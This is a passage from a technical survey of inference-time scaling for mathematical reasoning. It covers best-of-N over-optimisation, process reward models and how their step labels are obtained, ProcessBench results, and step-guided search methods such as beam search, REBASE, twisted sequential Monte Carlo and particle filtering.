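The first term reflects the risk that no right solution is in the pool, and the second reflects the verifier's errors. For p = 5%, going from 64 to 256 samples cuts the first term from 0.04 to almost zero but doubles the second. These terms give an upper limit on the loss, so a real verifier may do much better, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow as √N.

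Whether it grows in practice depends on the highest scores that wrong solutions get. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the top-scored right solution and the top-scored wrong one. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random right solution outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With thousands of samples, only the extreme scores matter. If both groups have bell-shaped score distributions, right solutions can have the higher mean and still lose in the end, because the group with the wider spread eventually produces the highest score. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

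n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of right and wrong solutions and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is only 7, and if they differ by 0.2, it is about 270,000. A modest change in the verifier can therefore decide whether the decline ever shows up in practice.

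Yano and colleagues then used recent reward models that rank highly on a standard test to score 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct solutions had a higher mean score, but incorrect ones often had a wider spread of scores, and this combination leads to a decline. The solutions came from older generators such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The accuracy of best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, so a user can't safely stop at the first sign of a decline. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the true quality of the best-of-n response either moves in one direction throughout or has a single peak or trough. As worded, the theorem covers any true reward, which is too broad. Suppose a solution is right only if its score lies between the 50th and 60th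 percentiles or in the top 1%. Best-of-n is then right 11% of the time with one sample, 13% with two, 9% with eight and 63% with 100. Guaranteeing at most one turn requires a simpler relation between score and quality, such as quality that rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples, but the best number depends on the problem and the verifier. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method estimates this number from responses whose true quality is known, so it needs an answer key or a trusted judge for a one-time calibration. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which returns solution i with probability proportional to exp(λs_i). A large λ approaches ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a random pick. With λ = 10, soft best-of-n returns C 69% of the time and B 30% in the eight-solution example. In a simulation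 where the verifier's scores were misleading only for the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 samples or more.

Yano and colleagues try to find when to stop sampling without using labels. After at least 32 samples, they fit two bell curves to the scores, assume that the higher-scoring curve belongs to the right solutions, and stop if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the sample count has passed the estimated n*. With the reward model that suffered most from over-optimisation, this improved accuracy and saved samples on the datasets where accuracy declined with more samples. Where accuracy kept rising, stopping early did not improve it. The rule fails if the wrong solutions form the higher-scoring curve, which is a serious possibility on hard problems.

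Huang and colleagues keep drawing samples but avoid always taking the top one. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each solution the weight

w_i = max(0, (s_i − λ)/β)

Here β sets how cautious the method is, and the program chooses the threshold λ so that the weights average 1. It then draws a solution with probability roughly proportional to its weight. In the eight-solution example with β = 0.1, λ is 0.60. All the A solutions get zero weight, and the method returns B about 56% of the time and C about 44%. For any fixed β, the guaranteed quality does not worsen as N grows.

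The table gives the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to a single sample, with a budget of 8,192 solutions and the best β for each case.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
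| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Changing the reward model made far more difference than changing the selection rule, and many of the differences between the two rules were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues expected this, because their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-N can fall short on tasks with finer grades of quality, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that this criticism may be overstated even there. The paper evaluates methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the returned response beats a rival's, and best-of-N does better by that measure than by average reward.

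Another approach lowers the scores of unusual solutions, on the theory that a verifier is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary solutions. The network makes larger errors on unusual solutions, and the program subtracts a multiple of the error from the score. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST on GSM8K, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. The penalty raised the peak to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at 512 samples.

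On harder problems, selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model, worked best. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it reached 22.1% at 512 samples, compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone and 11.0% for the two together. The gains may come partly from formatting. In one example, the solution that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Best-of-N also peaked at only 11.5% on MATH-500 in these experiments, although the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct got 27% with a single sample in the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed. The low score suggests that Yu and colleagues were measuring whether answers followed the required format as well as mathematical ability.

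### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

An outcome reward model scores a solution in a single pass, without generating text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the verifier to generate text, using examples of both solving problems and checking solutions. The verifier can then reason in writing about a finished solution before giving a verdict, and majority voting can combine several verdicts on the same solution. With best-of-N selection, accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3% on a set of algorithmic tasks and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K. These verifiers also outperformed verifiers that output only a score and language models that were only prompted to judge.

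As with votes on answers, extra verdicts do not correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time. They also take a lot of compute. Suppose a generator writes 32 solutions, and a verifier of the same size checks each one eight times, with each check as long as a solution. The verifier then writes 256 checks. With the same total number of generated tokens, the generator could have written 288 solutions and taken a majority vote.

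## Scoring individual reasoning steps

An outcome reward model learns only whether a solution ended in the right answer, so its labels do not show where a wrong solution failed. A process reward model learns from labels on separate steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes its output as

p_t = PRM(problem, steps 1 to t − 1, step t)

where p_t is the estimated probability that step t is correct. The scorer is usually a language model that outputs a number after the last token of each step. It reads from left to right, so p_t depends only on the text up to step t. One pass over a finished solution therefore gives all its step scores, and the same scorer also works on a prefix, which is what step-guided searches need.

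Training requires a label y_t for each step, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and usually minimises

loss = −Σ [y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t)], summed over the steps

For a good step, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. Getting the labels is the hard part, because a program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but there is no key for the intermediate steps.

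### Human labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted steps before the mark as correct and all later ones as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

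With 96 solutions per problem, majority voting got 22.3% of the final answers wrong. Weighting the votes by an outcome reward model cut this to 14.8%, and a process reward model cut it to 14.1%, so training on step labels helped very little. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge steps without those labels. Its step scores agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

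*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison on the harder MATH problems, with a generator built from GPT-4 and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. They mostly saw solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because such a solution must contain a mistake that the model missed. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

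The generator then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues report that best-of-N solved 78.2% of the problems with the process reward model and 72.4% with an outcome reward model, while majority voting solved 69.6%. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment, the large process reward model replaced the human labellers, and all the small reward models were trained on the same solutions. The small models trained on step labels still did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

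The likely reason is that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling a solution "wrong" provides little information unless the label also shows where the error is. Lightman and colleagues attribute the weaker result on GSM8K to its small number of step labels.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labelling is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with more generation. For each step, a language model writes N continuations from the prefix that ends in that step. A program then compares their final answers a_1 to a_N with the known answer a* and assigns one of two labels:

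hard label = 1 if at least one a_j equals a*, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (1/N) Σ 1(a_j = a*), summed over j = 1 to N

If two of eight continuations reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. The soft label directly estimates the continuation value, while the hard label only indicates whether at least one continuation succeeded.

Math-Shepherd used eight continuations per step and hard labels. With 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B, its scorer reached 47.0% on MATH-500 by best-of-N and 48.1% by weighted voting. An outcome reward model scored one to two points lower by the same two rules (45.3% and 47.0%), and majority voting reached 45.4%. Labelling took a lot of computation, because eight continuations after every step of a ten-step solution require about as much generation as 36 new solutions.

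These labels are noisy too. On 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time, and using more continuations made them less accurate. If the generator succeeds 10% of the time from some prefix, the chance that at least one continuation reaches the right answer, so that the last step is labelled good, is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. That label is wrong if the step contains an error but right if the step is correct and the problem is merely hard, and counting right answers cannot distinguish between the two cases.

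### Labels from a judging model

A language model can also judge the steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to analyse each paragraph of a solution in order, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error. This takes one written analysis per solution instead of dozens of continuations, but the labels contain the judge's mistakes.

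To train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the scorers they released, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and the continuations pointed to the same step as the first error. In one test, about 40% of 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a scorer trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000.

More recent work seeks step labels that depend less on a model's judgments. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for ordinary mathematical prose. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels each step by how much information it carries about the correct answer, and reports that models trained on these labels find errors better than models trained on labels from sampled continuations.

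### A correct step and a promising one

People and judging models label whether a step is correct, while sampled continuations measure whether success is likely from there. The two often disagree. Suppose a generator that solves the pen problem from the first section 70% of the time writes one of these lines (the percentages are invented):

| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success after it | Change |
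|---|---|---|---|
| "Three pens cost £2, and we need the price of twelve." | yes | 70% | 0 |
| "Twelve pens make four groups of three." | yes | 95% | +25 points |
| "One pen costs about £0.67." | yes, after rounding | 40% | −30 points |
| "Twelve pens make six groups of three." | no | 5% | −65 points |

The first line only restates the problem, so it makes no progress toward the answer. A correctness scorer should still give it close to 1, and a continuation-value scorer should give it 0.7. The PRM800K instructions reserved the neutral label for such steps.

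*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) proposes a formal definition that would connect the two meanings. It assumes that a solution reaches the right answer if and only if all its steps are correct. A step is then correct exactly when at least one right solution contains it, meaning its continuation value is above zero. The assumption often fails because a solution with incorrect steps can still reach the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand, a substantial share contained flawed steps, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

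Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step score should measure the change in the last column:

progress = Q(prefix with the step) − Q(prefix without it)

where Q is the continuation value. Suppose one prefix falls from 60% to 55% after its next step while another rises from 30% to 50%. A search that ranks prefixes by Q alone prefers the first, although its latest step did harm. Adding a multiple of the progress to Q can reverse the order and keep the second prefix alive.

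Progress also depends on which model writes the continuations. A weak model fails from nearly every prefix, and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every prefix, even after a useless step, so the measured progress is close to zero in both cases. In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a generator to maximise a strong model's Q, and it learned only to rephrase the question.

They therefore measure progress with a different model, called the prover. One convenient prover is best-of-K sampling from the generator itself, which counts as a success if any of the K attempts is correct. This turns a success chance q into 1 − (1 − q)^K. With K = 4, a step that raises q from 5% to 15% raises the prover's chance from 19% to 48%, so the progress is easier to see. With K = 32, a step that raises q from 40% to 60% makes no visible difference, because the prover almost always succeeds. K = 4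 worked best in the experiments, which used Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. The 9-billion model was a better prover for the 27-billion model than the 27-billion model itself.

The combined score raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 4% when it replaced an outcome reward model in best-of-128 selection, and by over 8% when it guided the search step by step. Similarly, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) finds mistakes by comparing a reward model's score at the end of each step with its score at the end of the previous one.

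### Combining the step scores

To compare finished solutions, a program has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. It can take the last score, the lowest, the average or the product. The choice can change the winner:

| Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.54** | 0.83 |
| Eight steps at 0.88 | 0.88 | **0.88** | 0.36 | 0.88 |
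| Nine steps at 0.99, with one at 0.10 in the middle | **0.99** | 0.10 | 0.09 | **0.90** |

The solution with an almost certain mistake in the middle ranks first by the average score or the last step's score, but not by the minimum or the product. The product also penalises length, so the short solution with one doubtful step ranks above the long one with no doubtful steps.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each p_t is the chance that step t is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the chance that every step is correct. A continuation value already takes account of the earlier steps, so multiplying these values doesn't give the chance of success. For example, a solution might have values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 as it approaches the right answer. Their product is about 0.32, although success is certain by the end. Zhang and colleagues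 therefore recommend using the last value for scorers trained on sampled continuations.

Their own results only partly support this. For a Qwen scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the last score gave 65.4% on average over seven benchmarks and the product 64.3%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the last score gave 66.1% and the product 67.6%. But another scorer built with the Math-Shepherd method, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, did better with the product (64.9%) than with the last score (63.1%). The differences are also small for good scorers. In the PRM800K experiments, the product solved 78.2% of the problems and the minimum 77.6%. It makes sense to test the rules on problems with known answers before choosing one.

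### How well the scorers find errors

ProcessBench is a common test of step scorers. It presents solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, and the scorer must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains the scoring. The benchmark measures accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and sound ones (b), then takes the harmonic mean:

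F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a scorer that approves almost everything gets a low F1. On Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, the Qwen scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data was right on 95.0% of the sound solutions but only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of the two is 49.5, while F1 is 7.7.

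The table below gives results from Zhang and colleagues. The last column shows best-of-8 accuracy over seven benchmarks for solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For comparison, majority voting scored 66.2%, and coverage was 74.7%.

| Scorer | How it learned to score | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 860,000 samples, continuations | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 860,000 samples, judging model | 46.5 | 65.3% |
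| Qwen, 7B | 264,000 samples, people (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | continuations and judge in agreement | 73.5 | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | continuations and judge in agreement | 78.3 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | outcome reward model | 38.9 | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompt only | 61.2 | 65.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | prompt only | 71.5 | 65.3% |
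| o1-mini, a reasoning model | prompt only | 87.9 | not given |

Of the first three scorers, the one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at selecting solutions. The outcome reward model was poor at finding errors and almost the best at selecting solutions. Best-of-N counts any correct final answer as a success, so rejecting solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty steps doesn't improve a scorer's result and may lower it. A high best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can judge steps. If a user needs only the final answer, a good outcome reward model may work just as well as a step scorer.

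Some process reward models have in effect become outcome reward models. Four of the open scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Most were also bad at detecting flawed reasoning in solutions with correct answers. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the original Math-Shepherd scorer detected the error 14% of the time, the PRM800K scorer 38%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 58%.

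Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat voting by 1.4 points with eight samples, but scoring every solution with a model as large as the generator roughly doubles the computation. With 64 samples on a partly different set of benchmarks, it scored 56.1% and voting scored 56.3%. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 59.2%, and the outcome reward model of the same size scored 60.5%. Coverage was 76.3%, so most of the selection gap remained.

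### Scorers that write out their reasoning

o1-mini, the best model in the table at finding errors, reasons at length before giving a verdict. Process reward models can also do this. *GPRM* (2026) trains a model to write an analysis of each step and then judge the step correct or incorrect. It adds each verdict to the model's input for the next step, so that later judgements can take earlier errors into account.

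A reasoning model can be better at finding errors than at recognising sound solutions. On one collection of Olympiad problems, QwQ-32B-Preview found 61.4% of the errors but approved only 54.6% of the sound solutions, so a search that relied on it would discard nearly half of its good solutions. When it compared the eight solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament, its accuracy as a selector rose from 65.3% to 67.6%.

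Trained scorers have improved slowly by the standards of the field. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from January 2025, the strongest overall on ProcessBench, although the paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH portion. Methods that avoid human labels have advanced further. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer without step labels and improves on a prompted judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on one of the Olympiad collections. Since o1-mini dates from 2024, a current reasoning model prompted as a judge would probably beat every score in the table.

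The benchmark PRMBench labels the type of each error as well as its location, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. A language model inserts the errors into solutions, and people check them.

### Beyond mathematics

Lightman and colleagues tested their scorers on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. With 100 samples per question, the process reward model selected a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for voting. In chemistry and physics, the outcome reward model did worse than voting and the process reward model did better, but there were only 60 chemistry questions and 45 physics questions.

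This transfer seems to depend on the generator being weaker than the scorer. On the science and engineering part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, selection with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B raised the 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy from 73.8% with voting to 81.1%. The 72-billion-parameter generator scored 84.9% with voting, but 82.3% when the same scorer selected the answers and 76.4% when the 7-billion-parameter scorer did.

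Specialised scorers now exist for other subjects, such as VersaPRM (2025) for general knowledge and CodePRM for programs. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, used both to check a new source of labels that needs neither answer keys nor judges. It comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A router inside the model assigns a probability to each expert, and the label for step i is

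C_i = M_i + H_i − D_i

where M is the average probability that the chosen experts received during the step, H is the same average for the start of the step, and D is the variation within the step. The method rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 within each solution. High M and H went with high scores from the reference scorers in nearly every setting, including general knowledge and code.

Deng and colleagues then trained a scorer on these labels and had generators rewrite their solutions from the lowest-scoring step onwards. The scorer was best or tied for best in all 30 combinations of generator and benchmark, and it beat the strongest rival process reward model by about 1.5 points on average. The benchmarks included code, logic and instruction following, and the generators were small models from 2025 or earlier. Because of the rescaling, even a flawless solution has a lowest-scoring step,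 so these labels are better suited to choosing which step to rewrite than to choosing between solutions.

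## Beam search and resampling guided by step scores

A search can use step scores to select which prefixes the generator continues. Beam search always keeps the highest-scored prefixes, while resampling methods pick prefixes at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be picked, so a good prefix that was wrongly scored low may still be continued.

### Beam search

Step-level beam search keeps N prefixes and tries C next steps for each of them.

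1. Sample some first steps, score them and keep the N best.
2. Sample C next steps for every kept prefix, which gives N × C longer prefixes.
3. Score them all and rank them in a single list.
4. Keep the top N and return to step 2 until the kept solutions are finished.
5. Return the answer of the highest-scored solution, or take a majority vote over all N.

Hariri and colleagues write steps 2 to 4 as one update:

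F(t + 1) = TopN(all one-step extensions of the prefixes in F(t); S)

where F(t) is the set of kept prefixes after t steps and S is the score. In standard beam search, S is the generator's own log-probability. The versions in this section use a learned score instead.

With N = 5 and C = 5, the generator writes 25 steps in every round and the program discards 20 of them. A ten-step problem therefore requires generating 250 steps, as many as 25 independent solutions would, but yields only five finished solutions. The search is worthwhile only if those five are much better than ordinary samples.

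Beam search tends to produce similar solutions because all the candidates compete in one list, so the extensions of a single prefix can take every place in the beam. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* measured diversity on MATH as one minus the average overlap in wording between solutions to the same problem. Independent samples scored 0.49 and beam search about 0.15.

The choice of S matters a lot, because a correct step may make no progress toward a solution. In one problem from the same paper, x₁ = a and xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + 1, and the task is to find how many of the numbers 2^xₙ − 1, starting from the first, can all be prime. Beam search ranked prefixes by the product of their step-correctness scores. It wrote out x₂ = 2a + 1, x₃ = 4a + 3 and so on up to x₂₁, and every line scored 1.000. A real proof found by another method had step scores between 0.90 and 0.99, with a product of 0.79, so this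 beam search would have ranked it below the useless list. Estimates of the continuation value are meant to avoid this problem.

### REBASE

Beam search gives each kept prefix the same number of continuations, whether its score is far above the others or barely good enough. REBASE (reward balanced search), which Wu and colleagues introduced, shares a fixed budget according to the scores. If B is the budget and R_j is the score of prefix j, that prefix gets

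W_j = round(B × exp(R_j / T) ÷ Σ exp(R_k / T)), summed over all prefixes k at the same depth

continuations. The balance temperature T controls how strongly the budget favours high scores. It is separate from the generator's sampling temperature. For a budget of 8 and three prefixes, the formula gives:

| Balance temperature | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
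| 0.2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 0.2, for example, the three exponentials are 90.0, 12.2 and 1.6. The top prefix has 87% of their sum, so it gets 7 of the 8 continuations (6.9 before rounding). Wu and colleagues used T = 0.1. If real scores lie close together, the split at that temperature is less extreme than the last row suggests, since prefixes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would get 6 and 2 continuations.

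The search starts with N first steps. Whenever a solution finishes, the budget falls by one, and the search ends when the budget reaches zero. It thus produces about as many finished solutions as ordinary sampling with the same N, and a vote can then choose among them. On MATH-500, 32 solutions from REBASE beat a much larger number of independent samples, with weighted voting in both cases:

| Generator | Independent samples | Accuracy | REBASE, 32 solutions |
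|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 256 | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | 256 | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | 64 | 46.7% | 49.2% |

With 32 independent samples, weighted voting with Llemma-7B scored 43.5%. REBASE scored 3.3 points higher with the same number of solutions and 18% more generation, and the gain came mainly from the harder problems. A plain vote over the REBASE solutions scored 46.1%, almost as high as the weighted vote over them, probably because the search had already removed most of the low-scoring solutions.

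By the paper's count, the REBASE run with Llemma-7B used about a seventh of the compute of the 256 samples. But this count leaves out the 34-billion-parameter step scorer. The paper lists the same compute, 125 trillion operations for 32 samples, for weighted voting, which uses the scorer, and for majority voting, which doesn't. At two operations per parameter per token, having the scorer read every token once adds nearly five times the generator's computation.

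Leaving out the scorer's compute hardly affects the comparison with weighted voting, since both methods need the scorer, but it undermines the claim that Llemma-7B with REBASE beats majority voting with Llemma-34B at every compute budget. With the scorer included, 32 REBASE solutions take about 870 trillion operations instead of the 148 trillion the paper counts. Llemma-34B could generate about 45 votes with 870 trillion operations, compared with about eight with 148 trillion.

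### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Resampling methods start from a description of the solutions they would like to produce:

target probability of a solution ∝ P(solution) × φ(solution)

where P is the generator's probability and φ is a final score. If φ is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, the target is the generator's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed.

Weighted voting can be seen as a rough way to reach this target. It samples from P and then weights each sample by φ, a technique called importance sampling. It is wasteful for long solutions, because most samples get almost no weight. If each step is right 80% of the time, 11% of ten-step solutions contain no error, but only 1% of twenty-step solutions do.

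Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give a version for language models. The program holds K prefixes, known as particles, and extends each one. It then draws K prefixes from this set with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Prefixes with high weights are likely to be copied and those with low weights tend to disappear. When the generator itself proposes the extensions, the weight is

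w_t = ψ(prefix after step t) ÷ ψ(prefix before step t)

The twist function ψ estimates the average final score of the solutions that could follow from a prefix. If φ marks right answers, the ideal ψ is the continuation value. Take four prefixes with invented values:

| Prefix | Value before the step | Value after it | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 40% |
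| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 20% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 25% |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 15% |

B is still twice as promising as C but has a lower weight because earlier rounds of resampling have already made prefixes with values of 0.50 more common than those with values of 0.20. Using the raw value again would count the same evidence twice, and dividing by the earlier value leaves only the new evidence. Over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final score divided by the starting value. Errors in ψ therefore waste samples without changing the target, but errors in φ do change it.

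Zhao and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as writing reviews with a chosen sentiment. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* applied it to mathematics, but used the square root of the continuation value as ψ. The paper proves that this reduces the variance of the weights when the generator proposes the steps, and the square root also worked better in practice. If two prefixes have values of 64% and 4%, the raw values differ by a factor of 16 and their square roots by a factor of 4, so resampling favors the higher-valued prefix less strongly.

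The experiments produced 240 solutions per problem in batches of 40, with at most five rounds of resampling and none in the first 50 tokens.

| Generator and benchmark | Plain vote | Best weighted vote | Resampling, plain vote | Resampling, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, GSM8K | 72.5% | 79.2% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Llemma-7B, MATH-500 | 41.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | 86.4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
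| DeepSeek-7B, MATH-500 | 52.8% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 60.8% |

The two plain votes differ only in how the program produced the solutions, so resampling itself added about three points on MATH-500 and three to six on GSM8K. Replacing the continuation values with step-correctness scores removed the benefit, which agrees with an earlier finding by Uesato and colleagues. Resampling also adds delay, because steps vary in length and particles that finish a step early have to wait for the others.

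Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, state how accurate ψ needs to be in terms of its Bellman error, the mismatch between a prefix's score and the average score of its next steps. A true continuation value equals the average of the values that follow it, so a score of 0.6 is inconsistent if the possible next steps average 0.5. Zhu and Lu prove that if this error is at most on the order of 1/T for solutions of T steps, sequential Monte Carlo reduces the compute required from exponential to polynomial in T. Roughly, an error factor of 1 + 1/T per step multiplies to less than 2.72 over a solution of any length, while a constant 10% per step multiplies to 117 over fifty steps. Longer solutions therefore need a more consistent scorer. Results of this kind are recent, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) points out that few guarantees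 cover a finite number of particles.

### Particle filtering

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form of resampling that works with an existing process reward model and needs no new training. The method extends each of N particles by one step, scores the resulting prefixes, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and draws N prefixes with replacement. It repeats this until every particle has finished.

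Particle filtering uses the same softmax formula as REBASE, but it draws the prefixes to continue at random, whereas REBASE rounds each prefix's share to a fixed number of continuations. As written, the algorithm also uses a temperature of 1, which favors high scores much less strongly than REBASE's 0.1. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give chances of 47%, 32% and 21% per draw. A weak prefix will often survive one round, but it is unlikely to survive many if its score stays low.

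Puri and colleagues argue that random draws are less prone to over-optimisation than a search for the highest-scored solution. They compared particle filtering with DVTS, a variant of beam search that runs several independent searches in parallel so that one prefix cannot fill the whole beam. On MATH-500, every method used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer and a budget of 64 solutions, except for the single solution generated at temperature zero.

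| Generator | One solution | Weighted voting | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The Llama models gained 12 to 15 points over weighted voting, and the Qwen models gained less than three. On AIME 2024, the gains over DVTS were one or two questions out of 30. Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times fewer solutions than DVTS for the same accuracy. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, DVTS needed 128 solutions to match particle filtering with 8. Puri and colleagues counted only solutions, leaving out the computation used by the scorer, which is seven times as large as the smallest generator.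 They also did not include majority voting, so the experiment cannot show whether the scorer was worth the extra computation.

Random copying can lose good prefixes by chance. If eight prefixes have equal weights, the probability that any given one disappears in eight draws with replacement is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. After many rounds, most of the particles may descend from one early step. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes early commitment to this loss of diversity and to overconfident scores, and adds a step to the filter that keeps the particles more varied.

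### Accepting or rejecting each step

Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC) avoids the loss of diversity by never copying a prefix from one solution to another. It writes N solutions independently and takes a majority vote at the end. Within each solution, it chooses every step as follows:

1. Sample a candidate next step from the generator.
2. Accept it with probability w = (V × Q)^α, where V estimates the chance that the step is correct and Q estimates the continuation value of the new prefix.
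3. After a rejection, sample another candidate, up to a limit of C.
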